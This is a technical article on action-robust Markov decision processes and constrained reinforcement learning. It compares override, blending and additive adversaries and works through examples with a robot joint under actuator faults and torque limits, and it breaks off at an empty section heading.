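# Action-robust Markov decision processes and actuator faults in constrained control

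## Background: decisions, cost limits and worst-case models

An action-robust Markov decision process is a model of sequential decision-making in which the action that takes effect can differ from the one the decision-maker chose. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is good in this model if it still performs well when that difference does as much harm as the model permits. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, proposed two versions, the PR-MDP and the NR-MDP, which differ in how an adversary interferes with the action. The model is used in reinforcement learning, where a program improves its policy by trial and error. Robots are often trained this way in a simulator, where a motor delivers exactly the torque (turning force) that the policy commands. Real motors can weaken, jam or reach their torque limits,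 and people and objects can bump into the robots.

### The Markov decision process

A single robot joint can illustrate the whole subject. Suppose that a motor swings a light link half a metre long, with a 2-kilogram weight at its end, and can produce at most 12 newton-metres of torque. If θ is the angle measured from hanging straight down, the joint obeys

m l² × angular acceleration = torque − b × angular velocity − m g l sin θ

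where m is the mass of the weight, l the length of the link, g the acceleration due to gravity and b a friction coefficient. Holding the link horizontal takes 9.8 newton-metres, so a healthy motor has a little strength to spare.

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes the control of such a joint as a series of steps, say a hundred a second. The state s is the joint's condition at each step, here its angle and velocity. The action a is the torque that the controller commands. The transition model P gives the probability of each next state s′ for every state and action, and the reward r(s, a) scores the step, for instance by how close the link is to a target angle. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). This assumption is easy to break without noticing.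 For example, if the motor has lost a third of its strength and the state records only angle and velocity, recent steps give information about the next state that the current state lacks.

A policy π assigns an action to each state, or a probability distribution over actions if it is stochastic. Its quality is the expected discounted return,

J_r(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

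where E averages over the random course of events and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, and the first two seconds of the joint's motion carry about 87 percent of them.

The value function V(s) is the return that a policy earns from state s onward. The Q function Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Both satisfy a Bellman equation, which separates the present step from everything after it:

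Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

For the best policy, V(s) is the largest value of r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] over all actions a. An algorithm can start from any guess at V and apply this rule repeatedly, and each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Grand-Clément proves that, with finitely many states and actions, one policy is optimal from every starting state and needs neither memory nor randomness. In worst-case models, the best policy may depend on the starting state and may need memory or randomness.

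### Limits on cost

An engineer could discourage the joint from swinging past a safe angle by subtracting a penalty from the reward, but would then have to choose the size of the penalty. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, point out that no straightforward relation connects such a weight to the behaviour of the final policy. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) states the limit directly. It adds a cost c(s, a), say 1 for every step that the joint spends beyond 110 degrees, and a budget B. The task, in the form that Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give it, is to

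maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ B

where J_c is the expected discounted total of the costs.

This limit applies to the average over runs, so a policy with zero cost in nine runs out of ten and a cost of 50 in the tenth meets a budget of 5. The cost is also discounted, so later violations count for less. With γ = 0.99, a joint that crosses 110 degrees after five seconds and stays beyond it adds a discounted cost of only about 0.66. An assessor should therefore ask for the undiscounted time spent beyond 110 degrees and the results of the worst runs, as well as J_c.

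The usual way to solve a CMDP is to put a price on cost. The price is a Lagrange multiplier, λ ≥ 0, and it combines reward and cost in a single quantity, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − B)

For a fixed λ, maximizing L amounts to solving an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. λ should rise if the resulting policy exceeds the budget and can fall if the policy stays under it. This search looks for the λ that minimizes the maximum of L over all policies. Finding that λ is the dual problem, and the original constrained task is the primal problem. The dual value is never below the primal value, because a policy within budget has J_c(π) − B ≤ 0 and so an L at least as large as its reward. Strong duality means the two values are equal.

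Suppose the joint has only two deterministic policies, a brisk one with reward 10 and cost 8 and a slow one with reward 6 and cost 0, and the budget is 4. With a Lagrange multiplier of 0.5, both policies have L = 8. Every other multiplier gives a higher maximum, so the dual value is 8. Only the slow policy is within budget, and its reward of 6 is 2 below the dual value. Allowing the controller to randomize removes this gap, because an even mixture of the two policies has cost 4 and reward 8.

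The general proof uses the same kind of mixing. Every policy has an occupation measure, which gives the discounted share of time the policy spends taking each action in each state. Reward and cost are both linear in this measure, and any blend of two occupation measures is the occupation measure of some policy. Paternain and colleagues use this to prove strong duality for CMDPs with bounded rewards, provided that at least one policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit (Slater's condition). This helps in practice because the dual problem is convex and has one unknown for each cost limit, whereas the primal is non-convex, so a search can get stuck on a poor policy.

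*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) claims that constrained learning is no harder than ordinary learning, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multipliers. The example above suggests caution, because even with the correct multiplier of 0.5, an ordinary algorithm could return the brisk policy alone, which uses twice the budget. The result also assumes a single transition model. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that strong duality can fail when the model is uncertain.

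### Worst-case models

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition model with an uncertainty set 𝒫 of models and judges each policy by its result under the worst of them:

max over π of ( min over P in 𝒫 of J_r(π, P) )

For the joint, 𝒫 might contain every model in which the weight is between 1.8 and 2.4 kilograms. The formula doesn't include the probabilities of these models, so an unlikely weight counts as much as a likely one. The engineer therefore decides how cautious the policy will be by setting the range. Domain randomization, a common alternative, draws the weight at random during training and optimizes average performance. Queeney and Benosman observe that this method works well in practice but lacks robustness guarantees.

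Grand-Clément shows that, for a general uncertainty set, finding the worst-case return of even one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for all large problems. Most methods therefore assume that the set is rectangular. Under s-rectangularity, the adversary picks the worst transitions out of each state independently of its picks at other states. Under (s, a)-rectangularity, it picks separately for each state-action pair. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that this lets the adversary respond to the action the controller has just taken.

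With rectangularity, the Bellman equation holds again, with a minimum over models inside it. But the assumption can make a policy too cautious. In the example with a range of weights, the same weight hangs on the link at every angle, but a rectangular adversary could make it heavy on the way up and light on the way down. A policy trained against that adversary prepares for a load that cannot exist. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) gives this excess caution as the reason researchers have looked for weaker assumptions than (s, a)-rectangularity.

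A max-min problem is also a zero-sum game between the controller and the adversary, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The game is in equilibrium when neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a small game that recurs in Grand-Clément's notes, the controller plays the first of two actions with probability x, the adversary chooses a number p between 0 and 1, and the controller receives xp + (1 − x)(1 − p). A controller that always plays the same action can receive 0, while one that plays each action with probability 1/2 receives 1/2 whatever the adversary does. Randomizing can therefore help the controller against an adversary, though it doesn't help in an ordinary MDP. Under (s, a)-rectangularity, the controller again doesn't need to randomize, because the adversary responds after the action is drawn.

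### When the executed action differs from the commanded one

So far, the action a has meant both the torque the controller commands and the torque that reaches the joint. In *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) attribute the difference between the two to noise, limited power and failures in the actuator (the motor or other device that turns commands into motion). They treat this difference separately from uncertainty about transitions, which covers inaccurate simulators and altered physical parameters. The two categories overlap mathematically, because any fixed rule for altering the torque, combined with the physics of the joint, yields a new transition model. For engineering purposes, it still helps to distinguish three kinds of event.

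A brief disturbance is an outside force that acts for a moment on a healthy machine. If something applies a torque of 5 newton-metres to the link for a twentieth of a second, the joint's velocity changes by about 0.5 radians per second, and the motor can then use its full strength to recover.

A lasting actuator fault changes how the motor responds to every command after the fault begins. *Fault tolerant funnel control for uncertain linear systems* (2019) lists loss of efficiency, sticking, locking, bias and saturation among such faults. *A survey of modularized backstepping control design approaches to nonlinear ODE systems* (2023) says that the timing of failures is normally uncertain and that failures are often unrecoverable. If the joint's motor delivers only 70 percent of each command, it can produce at most 8.4 newton-metres, which is too little for any policy to hold the link horizontal.

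A parameter shift changes the body that the motor moves but leaves the motor undamaged. Lengthening the link by 10 percent raises the torque from gravity on the joint by 10 percent and the joint's resistance to acceleration by 21 percent. The motor is still strong enough, but the commands that suited the shorter link are now wrong by an amount that depends on the angle and the acceleration.

The boundaries between these events are blurry. A loose connector causes an intermittent fault, and an outside force can last as long as any fault. *Adaptive PD-like Fault Tolerant Controller for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) notes that disturbances and faults can enter the equations through the same channel with identical mathematical properties, and relies on a residual signal to detect the fault. Tessler and colleagues liken a heavier robot to one with an adversary pushing against it. The three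 events still need different tests. A policy that recovers from every knock may do so only because the motor has its full strength, which a weakened motor lacks, and neither a knock test nor a weakened-motor test shows how the policy handles a longer link.

| Event | What the tester changes | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|
| Brief disturbance | Applies a push of known size and duration at varied moments; motor and body stay as in training | Largest angle reached, cost during recovery, time to return to the target |
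| Lasting actuator fault | Imposes one fault from a chosen step to the end of the run, and repeats this over a range of severities | Undiscounted cost after onset, and the severity at which the task becomes physically impossible |
| Parameter shift | Sets mass, length or friction before the run begins, singly and together; motor stays healthy | Reward and undiscounted cost across the whole range |

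Runs with a lasting fault or a parameter shift should also be long enough for a policy with memory to use what it observes. Grand-Clément works through a case that resembles a motor that may be wired backwards. One of two commands leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, and the system then returns to its starting point. The controller does not know which command is which. With γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory guesses each time and has a worst-case return of about 2.4. A policy that guesses once and then acts on the result reaches about 4.3. If the uncertainty set also contains every blend of the two wirings, including one in which each command works half the time, memory no longer improves the worst-case return. A controller trained against such a set therefore gains no worst-case return from diagnosing the fault, even where diagnosis would help on a real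 machine.

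## Choosing how the adversary acts: occasional override or constant perturbation

A robust policy needs an uncertainty set, which is hard to specify for a real machine. The action-robust approach instead introduces an adversary that can interfere only through the machine's actions. The engineer sets one number, the adversary's strength, which determines the set of models. Tessler and colleagues regard this as a major advantage over other robust methods but also as a restriction, because such an adversary cannot produce every kind of worst case. In their PR-MDP, the adversary occasionally takes over completely, while in their NR-MDP it supplies part of every action.

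### Override and blending

In a probabilistic action-robust MDP (PR-MDP), the controller follows a policy π and the adversary follows a policy ν. At each step, the adversary's action replaces the controller's with probability ρ, so the machine in effect follows the mixture

(1 − ρ)π + ρν

The controller wants the policy that earns the highest return against the most damaging ν:

max over π of ( min over ν of J_r((1 − ρ)π + ρν) )

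In a noisy action-robust MDP (NR-MDP), the controller draws an action a from π, the adversary draws ā from ν, and the machine executes a weighted average of the two at every step. If e_t is the action executed at step t, the objective is

max over π of ( min over ν of E[ r(s₀, e₀) + γ r(s₁, e₁) + … ] ), with e_t = (1 − α)a_t + αā_t

The next state also depends on e_t. Blending only makes sense if the average of two permitted actions is also permitted. This is true of torques between −12 and 12 newton-metres, but not of the gears in a gearbox. Override works for both. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies override to medical advice, which a patient may refuse, forget or exceed. It uses ρ for the override probability, whereas Tessler and colleagues use α for the strength of both override and blending.

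Suppose the controller for the robot joint from the previous section commands 10 newton-metres to hold the link horizontal, and the adversary wants the link to drop. Under occasional override with ρ = 0.1, the joint delivers the full 10 newton-metres on about nine steps in ten and −12 on the others. Under constant perturbation with α = 0.1, it delivers 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 12 = 7.8 newton-metres on every step, which is also the average torque under override.

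This calculation can be used before training to check whether the adversary is too strong. At a strength of 0.1, a controller that always commands its maximum of 12 newton-metres delivers an average of only 9.6, which is less than the 9.8 needed to hold the link horizontal. No policy can hold it there for long against either adversary unless the strength is below about 0.09. Tessler and colleagues suggest an overly strong adversary as one possible reason their PR-MDP policy did worse than an ordinary one at balancing a pole.

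They compare override to a sudden push and blending to a constant interfering force, but both comparisons need care. At a hundred steps a second, ρ = 0.1 means about ten overrides a second. An override that turns a command of 12 into −12 for one step changes the joint's velocity by about 0.5 radians per second, roughly as much as the earlier push of 5 newton-metres for a twentieth of a second. Ten of these overrides a second act much like a steady force, because the link's inertia smooths them out. Representing one override every ten seconds would require ρ = 0.001.

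Long pushes are rarer still, because each step's override is drawn independently. With ρ = 0.1, the chance that the next five steps are all overrides is 1 in 100,000. If the controller ran at twenty steps a second instead, a single override would last as long as those five, so a value of ρ is hard to interpret without knowing the control rate.

An engineer who needs longer pushes can let the strength ρ vary with the state, an option Tessler and colleagues mention. The state would include a counter for the time left in the current push. Pushes would start at random, and ρ would be 1 during a push and 0 otherwise.

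The NR-MDP's blending weight is constant, but the adversary's force can vary and can reverse direction from one state to the next, much as the rectangular adversary changed the link's weight in mid-swing.

### The PR-MDP as a robust MDP

When the controller chooses action a in state s, the next state comes from P(s′ | s, a) with probability 1 − ρ. Otherwise it comes from whatever the adversary does. The overall distribution is

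(1 − ρ) P(s′ | s, a) + ρ P^ν(s′ | s)

where P^ν(s′ | s) is the average of P(s′ | s, b) over actions b drawn from ν. Each adversary policy ν thus produces one transition model, and together these models form an uncertainty set:

𝒫_ρ = { (1 − ρ)P + ρP^ν : ν any policy }

The reward changes in the same way, to (1 − ρ) r(s, a) + ρ r^ν(s). Tessler and colleagues conclude that the PR-MDP is a special case of a robust MDP. They write the sets of transitions and rewards separately, but the same ν must appear in both. Otherwise, the adversary could take its reward from one action and its transition from another, which would make it stronger than any override.

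The set 𝒫_ρ is convex, because the adversary can randomize, and s-rectangular, because ν can choose separately at each state. For such sets, with finitely many states and actions, Grand-Clément proves strong duality between controller and adversary. This means that the controller gets the same return whether it commits to its policy before the adversary does or after. The theorem allows for the possibility that the best policy has to randomize. In a PR-MDP it never has to, as the Bellman equation makes clear:

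V(s) = (1 − ρ) max over a of Q(s, a) + ρ min over b of Q(s, b)

with Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] as before. The controller's choice affects only the first term and the adversary's only the second. Neither would gain from knowing what the other is about to do, so the order of their choices doesn't matter and neither needs to be unpredictable. The controller can simply take the action with the largest Q.

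Tessler and colleagues prove this for continuous actions, provided rewards and transitions vary continuously with the action. Liu and colleagues prove it for tasks with a fixed number of steps and finitely many states and actions. In their setting, applying the equation at the last step and working backwards gives the best policy.

At each step, the controller acts as if it will not be overridden at that step. Q accounts for overrides at later steps. On the last step of a task, an optimal policy for the PR-MDP therefore acts the same way as an ordinary optimal policy. The two differ on earlier steps, where the robust policy avoids states in which an override would lose a lot of reward.

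For example, a walking robot might have to choose between two routes before its first step. The short route follows a ledge for two steps and gives a reward of 10 at the end, but if the adversary overrides either step, the robot falls and gets 0. The safe route gives a reward of 9 whatever the adversary does. Rewards are not discounted.

On the last step along the ledge, the best action leads to 10 and the worst to 0, so the robot's position is worth 10(1 − ρ). One step earlier, the best action leads to that position and the worst again leads to 0. The short route is therefore worth

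10(1 − ρ)²

This equals 9 when ρ = 1 − √0.9, or about 0.051. At ρ = 0.05 the short route is still slightly better, with a value of 9.03, but at ρ = 0.1 its value is only 8.1.

If overrides were random instead of hostile, and half of all actions were harmless on the ledge, the short route would be worth 10(1 − ρ/2)², and the robot would take it until ρ reached about 0.103. The length of the route matters even more. If the ledge took a hundred steps and any single override still caused a fall, the robot would switch to the safe route at ρ ≈ 0.001. A value of ρ that seems mild on a short task can therefore make a policy avoid every risk on a long one.

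Liu and colleagues interpret ρ as the maximum probability that the adversary takes control. The fixed-probability model covers this interpretation, because the adversary can use some of its overrides to take the action the controller would have taken anyway.

They also relate the model to total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. Every mixture (1 − ρ)π + ρν lies within distance ρ of π. If π is deterministic, every policy within that distance is also such a mixture, so the two definitions give the same set. If π randomizes, the sets differ. Suppose that π chooses between a good and a bad action with equal probability, and ρ is 0.1. Overrides can reduce the probability of the good action only to 0.45, but a policy within distance 0.1 of π can reduce it to 0.40.

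### When the NR-MDP calls for randomness

When the two actions are blended, the harm that ā does depends on the a it is averaged with. Suppose actions lie between −1 and 1 and the reward is the absolute value of the executed action, so −1 and 1 are equally good and 0 is worst. Let α be 0.1. If the controller always plays 1, the adversary plays −1, and the machine executes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Always playing −1 also gives a reward of 0.8, and any fixed action closer to 0 gives less, so 0.8 is the most that a fixed action can guarantee.

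If the controller instead picks 1 or −1 with equal probability, the adversary's contribution helps on one side as much as it hurts on the other:

½(0.9 + 0.1ā) + ½(0.9 − 0.1ā) = 0.9

This holds for every ā. No policy can guarantee more, because the adversary can play 0 and limit the reward to 0.9. The advantage of randomizing grows with α. At α = 0.5, the best fixed action guarantees a reward of 0, while the random choice guarantees 0.5. Tessler and colleagues use the same game with a squared reward, where at α = 0.1 the best fixed action guarantees 0.64 and the random choice 0.81.

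The order of moves also matters here if both sides must use fixed actions. The controller gets 0.8 if it commits first and 0.9 if the adversary does, in which case the adversary's best choice is 0. Strong duality therefore fails for deterministic policies, but it holds if the players can randomize.

An NR-MDP differs from a PR-MDP because of its uncertainty set. The set is also s-rectangular, but the adversary has to pick one ā without knowing whether the controller will play 1 or −1, and the worst reply to each is different. Grand-Clément shows that in such problems, with finitely many actions, the controller never has to mix more than d + 1 of them at a state, where d is the number of independent directions in which the adversary can vary the transitions out of that state.

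As with (s, a)-rectangular sets, randomizing stops helping if the adversary responds after the action is drawn. In the example, such an adversary would oppose each draw and lower the guarantee back to 0.8. An engineer should therefore ask whether the real disturbance can depend on the current command. A person who bumps into the robot doesn't know the command, but a weak amplifier's shortfall may depend on it directly.

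Many control tasks don't need randomness even in an NR-MDP. If Q is a concave function of the executed action, the average of two commands does at least as well as a random choice between them, whatever the adversary adds. For example, a reward of 1 − e² is concave, where e is the executed action and 0 is ideal. At α = 0.1, if the controller always commands 0, the adversary can't push the executed action more than 0.1 from the ideal, so the reward is at least 0.99. Randomness is useful when two opposite actions are good and the middle is bad, such as when an obstacle is straight ahead.

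In the concave case, the adversary benefits from being unpredictable. If the controller knew that ā would be 1, it could command −1/9 and cancel the disturbance completely.

Equal values of ρ and α are not equally severe. Under the same reward, if the controller commands 0, an override to 1 or −1 removes all of the reward for that step. With ρ = 0.1, the average loss is 0.1 per step, ten times the loss from blending with α = 0.1. The comparison reverses when the reward is the size of the action. For a fixed command of 1 or −1, override then reduces the reward by 0.1 per step on average, because the adversary chooses 0, while blending reduces it by 0.2.

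Under blending, the robot's decision in the two-route example depends on the margin for error at each step, whereas under override it depends on how many steps the robot spends exposed. Suppose the robot stays on the ledge as long as its executed action is within 0.25 of 0. For any α up to 0.25, it can command 0 and collect the full 10 on the short route, however many steps the route takes. Above 0.25, an adversary that pushes left or right at random makes the robot fall at least half the time on each step, even if the robot randomizes too. The short route, which takes two steps, is then worth at most 2.5.

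Randomized policies also have practical drawbacks. Grand-Clément points out that they need a new random draw each time the system visits a state, and that it is hard to explain to practitioners why part of the decision should be random. On the joint, a policy that switched randomly between full torque in each direction a hundred times a second would mostly shake the link. Tessler and colleagues train deterministic policies for both models, and acknowledge that this can miss the best policy for the NR-MDP.

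### A fixed bound on the perturbation

A third formulation drops the weighted average and adds a disturbance directly to the command. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, call it the action-adversarial MDP. The machine executes a + δ, where the adversary chooses δ, and no component of δ can be larger than ε in size:

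max over π of ( min over ν of E[ r(s₀, a₀ + δ₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁ + δ₁) + … ] ), with every component of δ_t between −ε and ε

For a robot with several motors, each component is the disturbance to one motor. The adversary can disturb every motor by the full ε at once, just as an override in the PR-MDP replaces all the commands together.

Scaling the actions to lie between −1 and 1 makes ε and α comparable. An NR-MDP executes the action (1 − α)a + αā. The adversary's part, αā, is a disturbance of size at most α, and the controller's part, (1 − α)a, has size at most 1 − α. The NR-MDP is therefore the additive problem with ε = α, except that the controller's range is smaller by a fraction α.

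Blending changes the original command a by α(ā − a). The size of this change is at most α when the command is 0, but can reach 2α when the command is at its limit. An additive adversary therefore needs ε = 2α to reproduce everything that blending can do. The table gives the lowest torque, in newton-metres, that each adversary can make the joint execute in a single step, with ε as a fraction of the maximum torque.

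| Commanded torque | Override, on one step in ten (ρ = 0.1) | Blending (α = 0.1) | Additive (ε = 0.1) | Additive (ε = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −2.4 |
| 6 | −12 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 12 | −12 | 9.6 | 10.8 | 9.6 |

Nie and colleagues scale actions in this way and use ε from 0.15 to 0.3, depending on the task. Tessler and colleagues chose α = 0.1 for most of their comparisons. An ε of 0.2 is twice as strong as an α of 0.1 when the command is 0 and equally strong when the command is at its limit.

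The additive definition limits δ but not the sum a + δ, which can exceed what the motor can deliver. If the commanded torque is 12 newton-metres and ε is 0.2, the formula allows an executed torque of 14.4. The engineer has to clip the sum at the motor's limits, or the adversary will sometimes make the simulated robot stronger than the real one. An NR-MDP doesn't have this problem, because a weighted average of two permitted torques is always within the permitted range.

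Randomizing can help in the additive problem too, because the adversary sees the state but not the action the controller has drawn. If the reward is again the size of the executed action and ε is 0.1, the best fixed action guarantees a reward of 0.9. A random choice between 1 and −1, with equal probability, guarantees 0.95 on average with clipping and 1 without it.

The order of moves therefore matters here, as it does in the NR-MDP. With fixed actions, the controller gets 0.9 if it commits first and 1 if the adversary does. Nie and colleagues exchange the maximum over actions and the minimum over disturbances near the end of their convergence proof, but this example shows that the exchange is invalid in general. The equation should keep the maximum and minimum in the same order as the objective.

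### What speaks for each choice

The PR-MDP has the strongest theory, with a deterministic optimal policy, a Bellman equation that separates the two players, and strong duality without randomized policies. It also works with discrete actions. In the experiments of Tessler and colleagues, its performance varied more regularly with the adversary's strength than the NR-MDP's did, which made it easier to tune. It suits problems in which something occasionally replaces the whole command, or in which a single wrong action could be disastrous. But an override can always use the machine's full range of actions, so if the real disturbances are small, the policy will guard against large ones that never occur. Lowering ρ makes overrides less frequent but does not limit their size.

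Blending is the better model when the disturbance is always present but limited in size. The strength α is the share of the executed action that the controller doesn't control, so the engineer can compare it with the torque the task requires, as in the calculation for the horizontal link. However, the best policy may be random, and a method that considers only deterministic policies may give a lower guarantee.

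The additive bound is convenient when the engineer has measured the error. If bench tests show that the joint's torque always stays within 0.6 newton-metres of the command, ε is 0.05. Converting the same measurement into α is awkward, because blending disturbs large commands more than small ones. But if the error grows with the command, a constant ε is too loose for small commands or too tight for large ones.

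All three can alter the dynamics only in ways that some change of action could produce. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, lists this as a limitation of action perturbation in general. Strengthening the adversary with a larger ρ, α or ε makes the policy more cautious about the same kind of disturbance but doesn't remove the limitation.

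The adversary's strength can also vary. Nie and colleagues name the constant bound as a limitation of their model, since real disturbances may vary within a single run. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) describes a method that adjusts the strength during training. It tracks a moving average of the distance between the controller's action and the adversary's, and weakens the attack when the two are close. The engineer doesn't have to choose one value in advance, but the resulting policy no longer corresponds to a max-min problem with a single stated strength. An assessor would have to test it at several strengths to learn how much disturbance it can tolerate.

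## Matching the adversary to actuator faults and torque limits

To choose the adversary's strength, an engineer needs to know which real faults each strength covers. An adversary covers a fault if it can make the joint execute exactly what the faulty motor would. The policy's worst-case return against the adversary is then a lower bound on its return with the fault.

### An equation for each fault

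Let a be the command and e the executed action, both as fractions of the motor's maximum torque, so that 1 means 12 newton-metres on the example joint. Stolte (2021), in *Actuator Fault-Tolerant Vehicle Motion Control*, surveys 172 publications on road vehicles and gives a general equation for actuator faults. In the present notation it is

e = k a + b

where k is the effectiveness, from 1 for a healthy motor to 0 for one that delivers no torque, and b is an unwanted extra torque. Both can change during a run. The table lists the common cases, including three that need an equation of their own. The function clip(x, low, high) replaces any value of x outside the range from low to high with the nearest end of the range.

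| Fault | What the joint executes |
|---|---|
| Weakening | e = k a, with k between 0 and 1 |
| Power loss | e = 0, which is weakening with k = 0 |
| Stuck output | e = c, whatever the command |
| Bias | e = clip(a + b, −1, 1) |
| Saturation at a fraction u of full torque | e = clip(a, −u, u) |
| Delay of d steps | e at step t equals a at step t − d |
| Locked joint | The angle stays at θ_L and the velocity at 0, whatever the torque |

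Research has covered some of these faults more than others. Of the publications in Stolte's survey, 66 consider zero torque and 54 a reduced torque range, but only 15 consider a constant unwanted torque and six a wheel that locks or spins. Stolte also notes that work on additive faults mostly leaves out the actuator's physical limits. The equation for bias, like the additive adversary, needs a clip to keep the torque within those limits.

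Notation differs between papers, so copied values can be misread. In *Exponential Auto-Tuning Fault-Tolerant Control of N Degrees-of-Freedom Manipulators Subject to Torque Constraints* (2023), the fault variable is the share of control that the motor has lost, so 0 means healthy. An engineer who used a value of 0.2 from that paper as k would simulate a motor that had lost 80 percent of its torque instead of 20. The paper also gives each fault a rate of development, and a fault with a low rate is almost unnoticeable at first.

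Weakening and saturation both lower the largest torque the motor can deliver, but only weakening also reduces the torque from small commands. Holding the link 10 degrees from vertical takes 1.7 newton-metres. A motor capped at half its maximum torque delivers all of it, while a motor weakened to k = 0.5 delivers 0.85. The controller can compensate for the weakened motor by doubling its command, as long as the doubled command stays within the limit.

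The order in which the simulator clips and weakens the action therefore also matters. Suppose k is 0.5 and the policy's raw output is 1.5. Clipping before weakening gives 0.5, but weakening before clipping gives 0.75. A simulator that weakens first lets the policy recover torque that a damaged motor may not have.

A joint that loses power swings freely, but a locked joint can't move at all, and no torque command within the motor's range can imitate that. If the example link is turning at 2 radians per second, stopping it within one 0.01-second step takes 100 newton-metres, more than eight times what the motor can produce.

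Many walking robots avoid this difficulty because their policies output target angles. A low-level PD controller then produces a torque proportional to the distance from the target, minus a damping term. *FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) simulates a locked joint on a four-legged robot with an arm by clipping the target to within 0.05 radians of the angle where the joint locked. The motor holds the joint near that angle, but a strong enough outside force could still move it, unlike a joint that has really jammed.

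Target angles make power loss harder to simulate correctly. Zhong and colleagues multiply the PD controller's torque by k, so a joint with k = 0 goes limp. For robots with target angles, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, instead multiply the target's offset from a default pose by k. With k = 0, the target becomes the default pose, and the motor drives the joint there with its full strength. This simulates a stuck target, and a policy that copes with it may still fall when a joint goes limp.

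### Two meanings of a torque limit

A torque limit can be a physical limit of the motor or a rule about how to use it. With a physical limit, the motor delivers less torque than the command specifies when the command is too large. When the limit is a rule, the motor delivers the full commanded torque, and the engineer counts any torque above the limit as a violation.

The physical limit of an electric motor falls with speed. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes its supply, which leaves less voltage to drive the current that produces torque. *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2023) describes the available combinations of torque and speed as a region shaped roughly like a trapezoid. Olsen and Alexis (2026), in *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning*, give an equation for this shape, which they use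 to train a jumping robot for Mars. If ω is the joint's speed, the cap as a fraction of full torque is

u(ω) = 1 when |ω| ≤ ω_cut

u(ω) = 1 − (|ω| − ω_cut) / (ω₀ − ω_cut) when |ω| is between ω_cut and ω₀

u(ω) = 0 when |ω| ≥ ω₀

where ω_cut is the highest speed at which full torque is available and ω₀ is the speed at which the motor has no torque left. If the example joint had ω_cut = 10 and ω₀ = 30 radians per second, its cap at 20 radians per second would be 6 newton-metres.

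For very fast motion, this straight line is too generous. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, derive the cap from the motor's voltage limit:

(R i + N ω ψ)² + (N ω L i)² ≤ V²

Here i is the current that produces torque, ω is the motor's own speed, N is the number of pairs of magnetic poles, R is the resistance, ψ is the magnetic flux linkage, L is the inductance and V is the usable voltage. Torque is proportional to i. Simpler models omit the second squared term, the voltage that rotation under load uses up without producing torque. This term grows with speed, so omitting it overstates the available torque most when the robot is running fastest.

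Tao and colleagues trained policies for a 36.5-kilogram robot with different torque caps and compared them in a second simulator with realistic limits. The policy trained with the full equation reached 12.4 metres per second. One trained with the simpler model reached 11.7, and one trained with a constant cap reached 11.0 and made the body pitch and roll more. Tao and colleagues explain that a policy trained without the falling cap learns to rely on torque that the real motor cannot supply, then loses power and oscillates when the hardware clips its commands. Outdoors, the policy trained with the full equation reached 11.65 metres per second.

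A rule has a different source. Suppose the gearbox on the example joint would wear out quickly above 9 newton-metres, even though the motor can produce 12. In the language of a CMDP, the rule is a cost:

c(s, e) = 1 if |e| > 0.75, and 0 otherwise

with a budget B for its discounted total. Holding the link horizontal takes 9.8 newton-metres, so every step in that position costs 1. With γ = 0.99 and a budget of 5, the joint can hold the link there for five steps at the start of a run. If 9 newton-metres were instead the most the motor could produce, the link would sink immediately and the cost would stay at zero.

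If an engineer models a physical torque limit as a penalty, the policy trains in a simulator where it can exceed the limit by accepting the penalty, but the real machine can't produce the extra torque. If the engineer models a rule that limits torque as a clip, the policy has no reason to keep its commands low, because in the simulator a command of 12 has the same effect as a command of 9. The policy may then break the rule on hardware unless the robot's own controller applies the same clip.

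Olsen and Alexis clip torque in simulation at 10 newton-metres for walking and 12 for turning in mid-air, because the tasks need different amounts. Both limits are below the maximum their robot's motors can produce, which is 18.0 or 24.8 newton-metres depending on the joint. Zhong and colleagues subtract a small multiple of the squared torque from the reward, which discourages high torque without setting a limit.

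With an adversary present, the engineer also has to decide whether the rule applies to the command or to the executed torque. Gearbox wear depends on the executed torque, so the controller must leave room for the adversary's share. Under blending with α = 0.1, the command must stay within (0.75 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.72 of the maximum, or about 8.7 newton-metres, to guarantee that the executed torque stays within 9 newton-metres. Under override with ρ = 0.1, the adversary can use full torque one step in ten whatever the controller does. The worst-case discounted cost is then at least 0.1 × 100 = 10, so no policy can meet a budget of 5.

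### Which faults blending covers

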